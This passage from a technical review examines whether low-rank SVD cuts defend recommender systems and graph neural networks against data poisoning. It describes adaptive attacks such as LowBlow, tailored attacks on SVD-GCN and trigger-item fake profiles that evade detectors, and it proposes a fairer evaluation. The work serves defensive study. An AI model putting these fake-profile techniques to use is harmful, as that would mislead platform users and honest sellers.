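By the theorem, if an unpopular target has at most K ratings, fake ones included, its rebuilt score approaches zero for any user with a limited number of ratings. The scores of honest sellers' unpopular items, and of popular items the user has not tried, also approach zero. The recommendation list then depends on tiny differences between these scores, and the theorem does not determine whether the target ranks above the other items.

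### Giving unpopular items more weight

To counter both problems, Liu and colleagues propose *Item-Weighted PCA*, which chooses a rank-r projection P to maximise

Σⱼ wⱼ · ⟨xⱼ, x̂ⱼ⟩, with wⱼ = 1/‖xⱼ‖

where xⱼ is item j's recorded column, x̂ⱼ is its rebuilt column, and the angle brackets mean the sum of their cell-by-cell products. The length ‖xⱼ‖ serves as the measure of popularity. With all weights equal to 1, the method is ordinary PCA.

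On LastFM, the method reduced specialisation by 24.3% at rank 30 and raised recall for lists of 20 by 51.7% at rank 32, compared with ordinary PCA. On MovieLens, it reduced specialisation by 52.1% and raised recall by 16%. Rescaling every item's column to length one before the PCA reduced specialisation further but gave worse recommendations. Liu and colleagues suspect that the rescaling gives unpopular items too much weight.

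They solve the problem with a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation over matrices, and bound its running time by a multiple of m^5.5 for m items. Going from 1,200 films to 14,000 places would multiply that bound by about 740,000. An ordinary eigendecomposition seems to solve the problem faster, in time proportional to m³. Let D be the diagonal matrix of the weights. Because P is symmetric, the objective equals the trace of SP, where S = (DXᵀX + XᵀXD)/2. By Ky Fan's theorem, the r leading eigenvectors of S maximise this trace.

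The weighting could help attackers, who often promote unpopular items. A target with 25 ratings would get ten times the weight of an item with 2,500, even if most of the 25 came from fake users. Liu and colleagues did not test the method with fake users, but if it helps retain an obscure artist's fans, it would probably also help retain an obscure target's fans, including the fake ones.

### Popularity survives the cut

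*How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?* reports that item popularity closely matches the strongest item pattern in the predicted scores, with a cosine similarity above 0.98 for three models and three datasets. On film ratings from Douban, the most popular 20% of items accounted for 86.3% of the interactions but filled over 99.7% of the places in a matrix factorization model's recommendations.

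A theorem in *Popularity Bias Alignment Estimates* makes it possible to estimate how much of this popularity a rank cut retains, whatever the distribution of popularity. Let r be the list of every item's number of users, and let μ be the sum of the squares in r divided by the total number of users. A slightly weakened form of the theorem is

share of r retained at rank k ≥ 1 − σₖ₊₁²/μ

where the share refers to squared length. For Gowalla, μ is at least 1,650, the value it would have if all places were equally popular. At rank 3,500, σₖ₊₁² can be no more than about 157. The cut must therefore keep at least 90% of the popularity vector, and more if popularity is uneven. The theorem gives no such protection to a small group's tastes.

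Recommenders can also represent popularity separately. Cheng (2026), in *A Rank-One Popularity Component in Dot-Product Recommender Scores*, analyses models that use the softmax function to turn inner products into probabilities. For the best possible model, a score is the sum of three terms:

log(probability for this user / overall probability) + log(overall probability) + a constant for the user

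If an item makes up 1% of all choices but 4% of one user's, the first two terms are log 4 for the user's taste and log 0.01 for the item's popularity. The popularity term is the same for every user, so it adds a rank-one pattern to the table of scores. On shopping logs from Alibaba, giving popularity its own term reduced the popularity component in the learned inner products by 98.6%. Predictions of held-out choices became slightly less accurate, and accuracy traded off against the variety of items recommended. In principle, separating out popularity before a rank cut would leave more of the retained patterns for taste.

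### Embedding size and variety

Ohsaka and Togashi (2023), in *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems*, tested the effect of limiting rank through embedding size instead. They trained a weighted matrix factorization model with 64 to 4,096 dimensions on MovieLens 20M and the Million Song Dataset, and with 8 to 512 on Epinions review data. On all three datasets, the models with the smallest embeddings recommended the most popular items. Recall stopped improving at about 1,024 dimensions on MovieLens, but was still rising at the larger sizes tested on the other two datasets.

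On MovieLens and Epinions, longer embeddings also allowed the system to recommend a larger part of the catalogue. Some pairs of models had almost the same recall but differed substantially in how many different items they recommended. An operator who chooses a rank by recall alone could therefore reduce the range of recommended items without noticing.

The effect can grow over time because a recommender is retrained on users' choices among the items it shows. Ohsaka and Togashi simulated this by training a model on half of each user's recorded choices and showing each user 50 new items. If a shown item was among the user's other recorded choices, they added it to the training data, and then they retrained the model and repeated the process. On MovieLens, embeddings of 128 and 256 numbers did slightly worse than 64 in the first round and better in later ones. On the song data, the training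 data for the 64-number model kept growing, but the added choices covered only a small part of the catalogue.

Their explanation is that short embeddings allow fewer different rankings. Four items with two-number embeddings can appear in at most 12 of the 24 possible orders, whatever vector the user has. In general, n items with embeddings of length d allow at most n^min(K, 2d) different lists of length K. For lists of 50, however, this limit reaches n⁵⁰ once d is 25, which is more than the number of possible lists. So the limit cannot explain the differences between embeddings of 64 and 1,024 numbers. *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?* finds that training favours the popularity pattern first, which may be a better explanation.

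### A niche group and a group of fakes

Suppose 100 users have rated only a popular item P, ten honest fans have rated P and a niche item N, and ten fake users have rated P and a target item T. Each group of ten fills a block of ten users by two items, which taken alone has a singular value of √20, or about 4.5. The whole table has singular values of about 11.0, 3.2 and 2.9.

The table shows each kind of user's row, with the values for P, N and T in that order.

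| User | Recorded | Cut to rank 1 | Cut to rank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated P only | 1, 0, 0 | 0.98, 0.09, 0.09 | 0.98, 0.09, 0.09 |
| Honest fan of N | 1, 1, 0 | 1.07, 0.10, 0.10 | 1.07, 0.60, −0.40 |
| Fake promoting T | 1, 0, 1 | 1.07, 0.10, 0.10 | 1.07, −0.40, 0.60 |

At rank 1, the honest fans' score for N falls from 1 to 0.10, the same as their score for T, which they have never rated. Rank 2 preserves most of their interest in N, but also the fakes' rating of T. The 100 other users get a score of 0.09 for T at both ranks. Lowering the rank from 2 to 1 therefore harms the honest fans without protecting anyone from the promotion.

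No other rank would help, because swapping the names of N and T turns one small group into the other. Any method that uses only this table must therefore treat the two groups alike. Chen and colleagues' proof that some attacks defeat every algorithm relies on a similar symmetry. Real groups rarely match this exactly, but a rank cut uses only the size and direction of patterns, so it can still fail to separate groups that a person would easily tell apart.

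### Computing cost

Gowalla's matrix of 13,100 users and 14,000 places has about 183 million cells. About 550,000 of them contain a visit, and storing just those takes a few megabytes. After a rank cut of the whole matrix, nearly every cell is non-zero. Storing the rebuilt matrix at eight bytes per cell takes about 1.5 gigabytes, and a training method that goes through every non-zero entry has about 330 times as many to process.

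Finding the patterns is also expensive at high ranks. Hong and colleagues give the cost of a fast randomised SVD as proportional to

users × items × log k + (users + items) × k²

For Gowalla, the second term grows from about 0.4 billion at k = 128 to about 330 billion at k = 3,500. Multiplying the patterns back together to fill every cell at rank 3,500 takes another 640 billion multiplications. Storing only the patterns, which contain 95 million numbers, saves just about half the space.

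The patches that Entezari and Papalexakis used require less computation. If each patch is 100 by 100 and the cut keeps 90 patterns, the same formula gives about 31 billion operations for all 18,340 patches, a tenth of the number for the whole-matrix SVD. Projecting the learned embeddings avoids the filled-in table but still requires an SVD of the ratings.

### Choosing a rank without knowing the attack

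Operators do not know which item an attacker will promote, so they cannot choose a rank by measuring how much of the promotion it removes. The most direct alternative is to hold out some of users' genuine choices, train the recommender at several ranks, and use the lowest rank that predicts those choices with an acceptable loss of accuracy. On Gowalla, an operator who accepts a loss of at most 2% has to use rank 5,000 instead of 3,500, even though rank 5,000 left more of the promotion in place.

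This test should use accounts that the operator has good reason to trust, because otherwise it favours ranks that predict fake accounts' hidden ratings well. The operator should also measure recall separately for users with unusual tastes and for unpopular items, because an average over all users can hide a large loss for a few.

Another approach is to keep every pattern stronger than chance would produce. In a table of Gowalla's size with visits scattered at random, all singular values except the first would be below about 12.7. Uneven popularity would raise this limit somewhat. But if 131 fakes have 50 visits each and share only their five targets, the pattern they form has a singular value of √(50 + 130 × 5), or about 26.5, so a cut at this level would probably keep it.

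Choosing a rank by its results against a known attack, as Entezari and Papalexakis partly did, makes the defence look better than it is. Even if ten settings work equally well, their measured results will differ by chance. If the hit ratio varies between runs with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, the best of ten independent results will on average be about 0.8 points below their shared true value. Some of the Gowalla settings differ by about this much.

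Tuning can also fit the rank to a real feature of one attack that the next attack lacks. A rank barely low enough to remove a pattern of strength 13 will fail against a pattern of strength 26. A fair test would fix the rank using only trusted data, then measure the target hit ratio with new targets, different attacks and several training runs for each.

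## Attackers who know about the rank cut

None of the attackers in Entezari and Papalexakis's experiments knew about the rank cut. Tang and colleagues had optimised their fake profiles against ordinary matrix factorization, so the defence changed the system after they had designed the attack. An *adaptive attacker* knows about the defence and takes it into account when designing the profiles.

How dangerous an attacker is depends on his knowledge, budget and constraints. He may know the rank k, how the operator divides the matrix into patches, which model trains on the result, and some or all of the genuine ratings. His budget is the number of fake profiles and the number of ratings in each. His constraints are that ratings must lie on the allowed scale, he cannot edit other users' ratings, and his profiles must get past any detector the operator runs.

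Researchers often assume that the attacker has complete knowledge of the system, which few real attackers have. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2016) accepts that this assumption seems extreme, but argues that it gives a robust assessment of how vulnerable a system is to highly motivated attackers. A failed attack proves little, because a better one may exist. Each attack therefore gives only an upper limit on the strength of a defence, and better-informed attackers tend to find lower limits.

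### What a promotion needs

If the operator recommends directly from the rebuilt matrix, then, as in Liu and colleagues' analysis, a user's score for the target item t is the sum of Pₜₗ over the items l that the user has clicked, where P = VVᵀ and V holds the item sides of the retained patterns. To reach many users, the attacker needs Pₜₗ to be positive for items that many users have clicked. Pₜₗ can be positive only if some retained pattern contains both t and l.

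Because P is a projection, P² = P, so the target's entries for all other items obey

Σ Pₜₗ² = Pₜₜ(1 − Pₜₜ)

If Pₜₜ = 0, the cut has removed the target completely. If Pₜₜ = 1, the target has a pattern to itself and no connection to any other item. In both cases the right-hand side is zero, and the promotion reaches nobody who hasn't already clicked the target. The attacker wants a value in between, and it need not be large. In the earlier two-item example, Pₜₜ was only about 0.0097, which makes the square root of the right-hand side 0.098, the score that the cut spread to all 100 honest users.

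An attacker who knows that the rank cut removes weak patterns wants to associate the target item with strong ones instead. The operator cannot discard strong patterns without also discarding the user tastes they represent.

An attacker who knows about the cut still needs fake accounts. In the same example, the honest users' scores for the target add up to 9.8, just under the number of fake accounts. If 1,000 honest users had rated the popular item instead of 100, each one's score for the target would be about 0.01, and the total would still be about ten. The attacker can choose which users share this total, but the target must still score higher than competing items to enter anyone's list.

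An operator could combine the cut with a detector that inspects the strong patterns. If a group of fake profiles had its own pattern, the cut would remove it if it was weak, and the detector could notice it if it was strong. Profiles that combine the target with popular items largely avoid both defences, since most of each profile follows the patterns of honest users.

### LowBlow, an attack on the rank-10 graph defence

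The most direct tests of informed attackers use graphs, where the task is to classify nodes and the attacker changes links. Entezari designed an attack called LowBlow against the rank-10 defence. It starts from δA, the matrix of link changes that Nettack makes around a target node. LowBlow computes the SVD of δA, replaces some of its leading patterns with those in the same positions of the original graph A, and adds the result to A. It modifies the matrix of node features in the same way.

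The table shows the share of target nodes that a graph neural network classified correctly.

| Graph and defence | CiteSeer | Cora-ML | PoliticalBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no defence | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Clean, rank-10 cut | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Nettack, no defence | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Nettack, rank-10 cut | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| LowBlow, no defence | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| LowBlow, rank-10 cut | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.38 |

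The cut recovered between two thirds and three quarters of the accuracy lost to Nettack, but only 33% to 38% of the accuracy lost to LowBlow. Entezari also combined it with t-PINE, a method that computes node embeddings from a low-rank tensor decomposition. Under LowBlow, adding the rank-10 cut before t-PINE reduced the share of target nodes classified correctly from 55% to 29% on CiteSeer and from 48% to 27% on Cora-ML, but raised it from 33% to 48% on PoliticalBlogs.

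Although LowBlow is called a "low-rank attack", it may do its damage by strengthening some of the graph's own patterns rather than Nettack's changes. Link changes at a single node have rank 2, so every pattern of δA after the second has a strength of zero. Entezari does not give the range of patterns replaced in the graphs, but a version of the attack for images replaces patterns 20 to 29. If the range for graphs is similar, LowBlow would leave Nettack's changes as they are and add a second copy of ten of the graph's own patterns. Those patterns would double in strength and could push some of the original top ten out of the rebuilt graph. The defence would then fail because it keeps the wrong patterns from the clean graph, while Nettack's changes remain as weak as before.

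Entezari argues that an operator would notice LowBlow. The attack visibly changes the number of links at the best-connected nodes, and the altered graph fails a statistical test that compares its distribution of links per node with the original graph's. When Entezari allowed only link changes that preserve this distribution, the singular values changed mainly for the weak patterns, as they do under Nettack. Entezari concludes that the defence works against attacks that go unnoticed.

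This reply has some weaknesses. Entezari reports that the test is so strict that it would reject 95% of pairs of samples drawn from the same distribution, so failing it is little evidence that a real operator would notice anything. Entezari also gives no classification accuracy for the constrained attack. The comparison of singular values shows where the changes lie, but an attack can do harm without changing the large singular values much, as the two-item example showed.

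### How SVD-GCN fared against a tailored attack

Other researchers call a graph neural network with this rank cut SVD-GCN. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) chose it and six other defences from a survey of 49 before running any experiments, then built a separate attack for each. Their attacker knows the data, the model, its parameters and the defence, and is limited only by the number of links he may add or remove.

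Standard attacks do badly against SVD-GCN. Nettack uses its budget on links that the cut filters out. Gradients also become unstable when two neighbouring singular values are close, because a tiny change to the graph can then alter which pattern the cut keeps. An attacker who relies on these gradients finds only weak attacks, which makes the defence look stronger than it is.

Mujkanovic and colleagues avoided this by replacing the cut with a simpler approximation during the search. They kept the rebuilt version of the clean graph fixed and weighted each possible link change by how much of that change would remain after the cut. The weight is the average of Pⱼⱼ over the link's two nodes, where Pⱼⱼ is the diagonal entry for node j of the projection onto the retained patterns, the quantity Liu and colleagues used to measure specialisation. They used the approximation only to find the attack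 and measured the damage on the intact defence.

On Cora ML, SVD-GCN's accuracy over all test nodes fell to 24% in one setting and 9% in another. The 24% apparently comes from attacks before training that changed 2.5% of the links (about 127), and the 9% from attacks after training that changed 5% (about 253). Cora ML has seven classes, so random guessing would be right about 14% of the time. Mujkanovic and colleagues left SVD-GCN out of their plot comparing defences with an undefended network because including its results would have made the others illegible.

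Measured robustness fell by 40% on average across all seven defences when the researchers replaced ordinary attacks with tailored ones. They had tuned every defence to improve robustness without lowering clean accuracy, so a careless choice of rank does not explain the result. They built a first working version of the attack in about three days.

Their strongest attacks on SVD-GCN tended to add links to nodes that already had many, whereas attacks on undefended networks favour nodes with few. In *GUARD*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) ran three attacks of the後者 kind on Cora and PubMed and found that they mostly connected target nodes to nodes with one or two links. The 50 nodes chosen most often accounted for almost 90% of the selections on Cora and 80% on PubMed. They explain that a graph network scales each neighbour's weight by 1/√d, where d is the neighbour's number of links, so a poorly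 connected neighbour has more influence per link.

This offers a simple explanation for Entezari's original observation. Against an undefended network, the most efficient links go to poorly connected nodes, which contribute little to the strong patterns. The attack therefore ends up in the weak patterns, because the attacker has no reason to avoid them. Once a rank cut makes such links useless, the attacker can switch to well-connected nodes, accepting less influence per link.

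The change also weakens the argument based on the distribution of links. Entezari estimates the shape of this distribution from the sum of log d over the nodes, where d is a node's number of links. One more link changes log d by about 0.41 for a node with two links, but by only 0.01 for a node with 100. The added links that survive the cut have one end at a node with many links, and the estimate is least sensitive to them at that end. Mujkanovic and colleagues did not require their attacks to preserve the distribution, but they cite earlier work by Zügner and Günnemann in which this requirement made almost no difference to an attack's success.

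They also criticise LowBlow for producing a graph in which nearly every pair of nodes has a fractional link, since no attacker could add 0.3 of a citation to a paper. Even with this freedom, LowBlow did less damage than an attack that adds and removes whole links.

Graph defences can perform poorly even against attacks that weren't designed to beat them. Alchihabi, En and Guo (2023), in *Efficient Low-Rank GNN Defense Against Structural Attacks*, tested the rank cut on Cora against Metattack, which alters the graph's links before training to lower a neural network's overall accuracy. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

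| Links changed | No defence | Rank cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.5 | 80.6 |
| 5% | 76.5 | 78.3 |
| 10% | 70.3 | 71.4 |
| 15% | 65.1 | 66.6 |
| 20% | 59.5 | 58.9 |
| 25% | 47.5 | 52.0 |

The cut loses about three points on clean data and gains at most 4.5 points under attack. Alchihabi and colleagues did much better with a method that starts from a truncated SVD and refines the patterns while the network trains. It reached 77.7% with a fifth of the links changed. But the method holds the largest singular values fixed because it assumes that an inconspicuous attack does not change them, and none of these tests used an attack designed to defeat the method.

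### What carries over to recommenders

We cannot infer from these figures how much a tailored attack would achieve against a recommender. The graph attacker wanted to cause as many wrong classifications as possible, whereas a promoter has to get one item into many recommendation lists. The graph attacker could also remove genuine links, but a fake user cannot delete other users' ratings.

In other respects, attacking a recommender is easier. Entezari's argument for the graph method relies on attackers having to preserve the number of links per node. Recommenders accept new users all the time, and an attacker can give each new account an ordinary number of ratings and spread most of them over items in proportion to their popularity. On Gowalla, the target is only one of 14,000 places, so its extra visitors would barely affect a test of the overall popularity distribution. To detect the attack,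 an operator would have to examine individual items or find some relation between the new accounts.

When Entezari moved an attack on images into stronger patterns, the pictures became so noisy and pixelated that anyone looking at them could see something was wrong. Rating matrices lack this protection because nobody inspects them by eye.

The ranks differ greatly too. The graph defence kept ten patterns for the 2,110 nodes of CiteSeer, or about 0.5% of the maximum. On Gowalla, Entezari and Papalexakis kept 3,500 patterns for 13,100 users, or 27%. Someone attacking a recommender can therefore use many more retained patterns. The operator could lower the rank, but would lose more accuracy.

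### Attacks on factorization models

Cheng and Hurley argued in 2009 that factorization and other model-based recommenders looked robust because early attackers had not aimed at them. They designed fake profiles with little similarity to one another, which were effective against recommenders that cluster users and could also evade PCA detection. Seminario and Wilson later found that fake profiles imitating especially influential users could manipulate SVD-based recommenders. Both teams adapted their profiles to a type of model but did not optimise them through a rank cut.

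The attack by Li and colleagues comes closer, because their attacker knows the learning algorithm and computes profiles that serve his goal while resembling normal users. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018), a survey, explains that the goal can be to change as many predictions as possible for unrated cells, to manipulate particular items, or a weighted mix of the two. Li and colleagues attacked alternating minimisation, which Wang and Xu used in their simulation, and *nuclear-norm minimisation*, which typically shrinks the singular values in the same way as the method of Pang and colleagues.

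Nuclear-norm minimisation acts as a softened rank cut, so an attacker who optimises against it has already optimised through such a cut. However, this cut is part of the recommender's own training. A defence that truncates the data and then trains another model on the reconstructed ratings adds a step that this attacker did not have to deal with.

*Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (2020) presents an attack on factorization models that produce ranked lists, and reports that it outperformed existing attacks. The attack uses an influence function to estimate how a small change to the training data would alter a model's predictions, without retraining the model for every candidate change. The model it targets has no separate truncation step.

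*IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the most explicit use of alignment with the tastes of honest users. The attacker wants to promote a target item that its intended audience has little interest in, so he chooses a *trigger item* that is easier to promote to those users and puts both items in the fake profiles. He optimises the profiles on his own matrix factorization model. Users drawn towards the trigger are then drawn towards the target too.

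On Amazon book data, ten fake accounts got the target item into the 20-item recommendation lists of 1.14% of the intended audience, while ten made with Tang and colleagues' method reached nobody. The experiment's percentages are all multiples of about 0.095%, which suggests an audience of about 1,050 users, so 1.14% is about 12 people.

The advantage over Tang and colleagues' attack may be smaller than this comparison implies. Mao and colleagues report two experiments on randomly chosen audiences with the same data, model and share of fakes. The hit ratio was zero for the older attack and 0.40% for their own in one experiment, and 0.31% and 0.74% in the other.

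None of their experiments includes a rank cut, and its effect is hard to predict. Suppose each fake profile has eight interactions, the average in this dataset, and shares only the target and the trigger with the others. The strongest pattern in the ten profiles then has a singular value of √(8 + 9 × 2), or about 5.1, the same as a single honest user with 26 interactions. A cut could easily remove a pattern this weak. But the trigger also links the target to patterns that honest users share, and some of that link could survive.

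Mao and colleagues tested whether detectors can find the fake profiles. They scored each detector by the probability that it rates a random fake profile as more suspicious than a random real one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. A simple detector based on which items occur together scored 0.72 when every fake profile contained both the target and the trigger. Putting both in only 30% of the fake profiles hid the connection better, lowering the score to 0.61, but it also cut the hit ratio by almost half, from 0.74% to 0.40%.

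The published detector "Catch the Black Sheep" scored at most 0.22. It consistently rated the fakes as less suspicious than real users, so reversing its ranking would have given a score of at least 0.78. But an operator would have no way of knowing to reverse it. Mehta's detector has the same problem when the fakes dominate the leading components.

Researchers also tested SharpAP and CLeaR, described earlier, against related defences, but neither attack includes those defences when it optimises its profiles.

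No attacker in any of these studies optimised through a separate rank cut, but many optimised through models that are low-rank by design. Tang and colleagues used embeddings of 128 numbers, so their predictions had a rank of at most 128, far below the 3,500 patterns that the defence kept. Their fake profiles still promoted the targets. A rank limit alone is evidently no obstacle to an attacker who plans for it.

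An attacker who knows about the rank cut may still need extra effort to defeat the defence, because the truncated SVD and Tang and colleagues' model treat blank cells differently and may not preserve the same connections. The attacker would try to regain the exposure that the targets lost in the Gowalla experiment when the cut came first, but the published results do not show how many more accounts this would take.

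### Choosing the rank at random

An operator could try to confuse an informed attacker by changing the rank unpredictably. Entezari argues that a random strategy is harder to attack than a fixed one, and tested this idea on images. The defence rebuilt batches of images from a low-rank tensor decomposition before a neural network classified them. The table shows the network's percentage accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, against three attacks that alter pixels slightly.

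| Choice of rank | PGD attack | FGSM attack | Iterated FGSM attack | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 11.1 | 18.4 | 7.5 | – |
| Fixed at 90 | 51.5 | 43.6 | 50.5 | 675 s |
| Random: 70, 90 or 110 | 50.5 | 42.7 | 49.7 | 710 s |
| Random: 3, 5 or 7, in patches of 8 by 8 pixels | 47.9 | 41.0 | 48.4 | 2,550 s |

Choosing at random among the three higher ranks lowered accuracy by about one point. Using small patches lowered it by about two to four points and took much more time. The table does not measure the benefit, because the attacks did not take the defence into account. Measuring it would require comparing an attacker who knows the fixed rank with one who knows only the set of possible ranks.

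In a recommender, choosing the rank at random can hurt an attacker whose profiles work at only one rank. If the attacker has made a pattern just strong enough to survive a cut at rank 5,000, a cut at 3,500 may remove it. But a higher rank retains every pattern that a lower one does, so a group of fake profiles whose pattern survives the lowest possible rank will survive every draw. When the profiles instead attach the target to popular items, the rank may hardly matter, as in the earlier example with a niche item and a target.

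Operators also retrain their systems, and each retraining gives the attacker another chance because his fake profiles stay in the data until someone removes them. Suppose an attack works at only one of three equally likely ranks. It would work a third of the time on average, but it has a 98% chance of working at least once in ten independent retrainings. Randomizing the rank would thus reduce the total exposure without preventing a temporary success, which may be enough for a seller with a new product.

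Honest users would notice the changes as well, because overall accuracy also depends on the rank. If an operator switched between ranks 3,500 and 5,000 on Gowalla, recommendations would be more accurate in some periods than in others, even without an attack.

### An experiment that would settle the question

The missing experiment would compare informed and uninformed attackers who have the same number of accounts. Researchers would choose the rank using only trusted data, then run a recommender with and without the rank cut on three versions of the data.

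| Fake profiles | Without the cut | With the cut |
|---|---|---|
| None | Normal exposure of the targets | Exposure that the cut itself creates or removes |
| Optimised without the cut | Full effect of an ordinary attack | Effect on an attacker the cut takes by surprise |
| Optimised through the cut | Price the attacker pays for specialising | Effect on an attacker who expects the cut |

For the bottom row, the attacker's optimisation has to include truncation, retraining and the final ranking. SVD gradients can be unstable, so researchers would need to search with a smoother approximation, as Mujkanovic and colleagues did for graphs, and then measure the result on the exact defence. They should try several attack methods and keep the strongest at each budget. Profiles made for other defences are a useful first check but can't replace attacks designed for this one. Mujkanovic and colleagues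 found that SVD-GCN would have partly passed a test made up of their attacks on the other models.

An adaptive attack might do little damage only because its optimiser failed. One way to check is to raise the rank until the cut changes almost nothing. The adaptive attack should then do about as well as an ordinary attack on the undefended recommender. Another check is to add fake accounts until the attack succeeds. If it still fails when fake accounts outnumber honest users, a failed optimiser is a more likely explanation than a successful defence.

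The experiment should also test an equally large but unrelated change to the training data, such as altering randomly chosen cells, and give the attacker the same opportunity to adapt to it. This would separate the effect of the rank cut from the effect of disturbing the data in any way.

The most useful result would be the number of accounts an attacker needs, with and without the rank cut, to raise the target hit ratio one percentage point above the same system's clean level. If the cut raises that number from 40 to 50, it offers little protection, but if it raises it to 400, it could be worth some loss of accuracy. Experiments should vary the attacker's accounts from 0.05% of users to at least 1%, and the targets should include new, unpopular and popular items.

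Each combination needs several training runs, because the attack's effect is a difference between two measurements and the defence's benefit is a difference between two such effects. If the hit ratio varies between runs with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, about eight runs per cell of the table would give an 80% chance of detecting a one-point benefit at the usual 5% significance level. Researchers should then repeat the tests with a detector in place, since an attacker who must evade both the detector and the cut may need more accounts than either would require alone.
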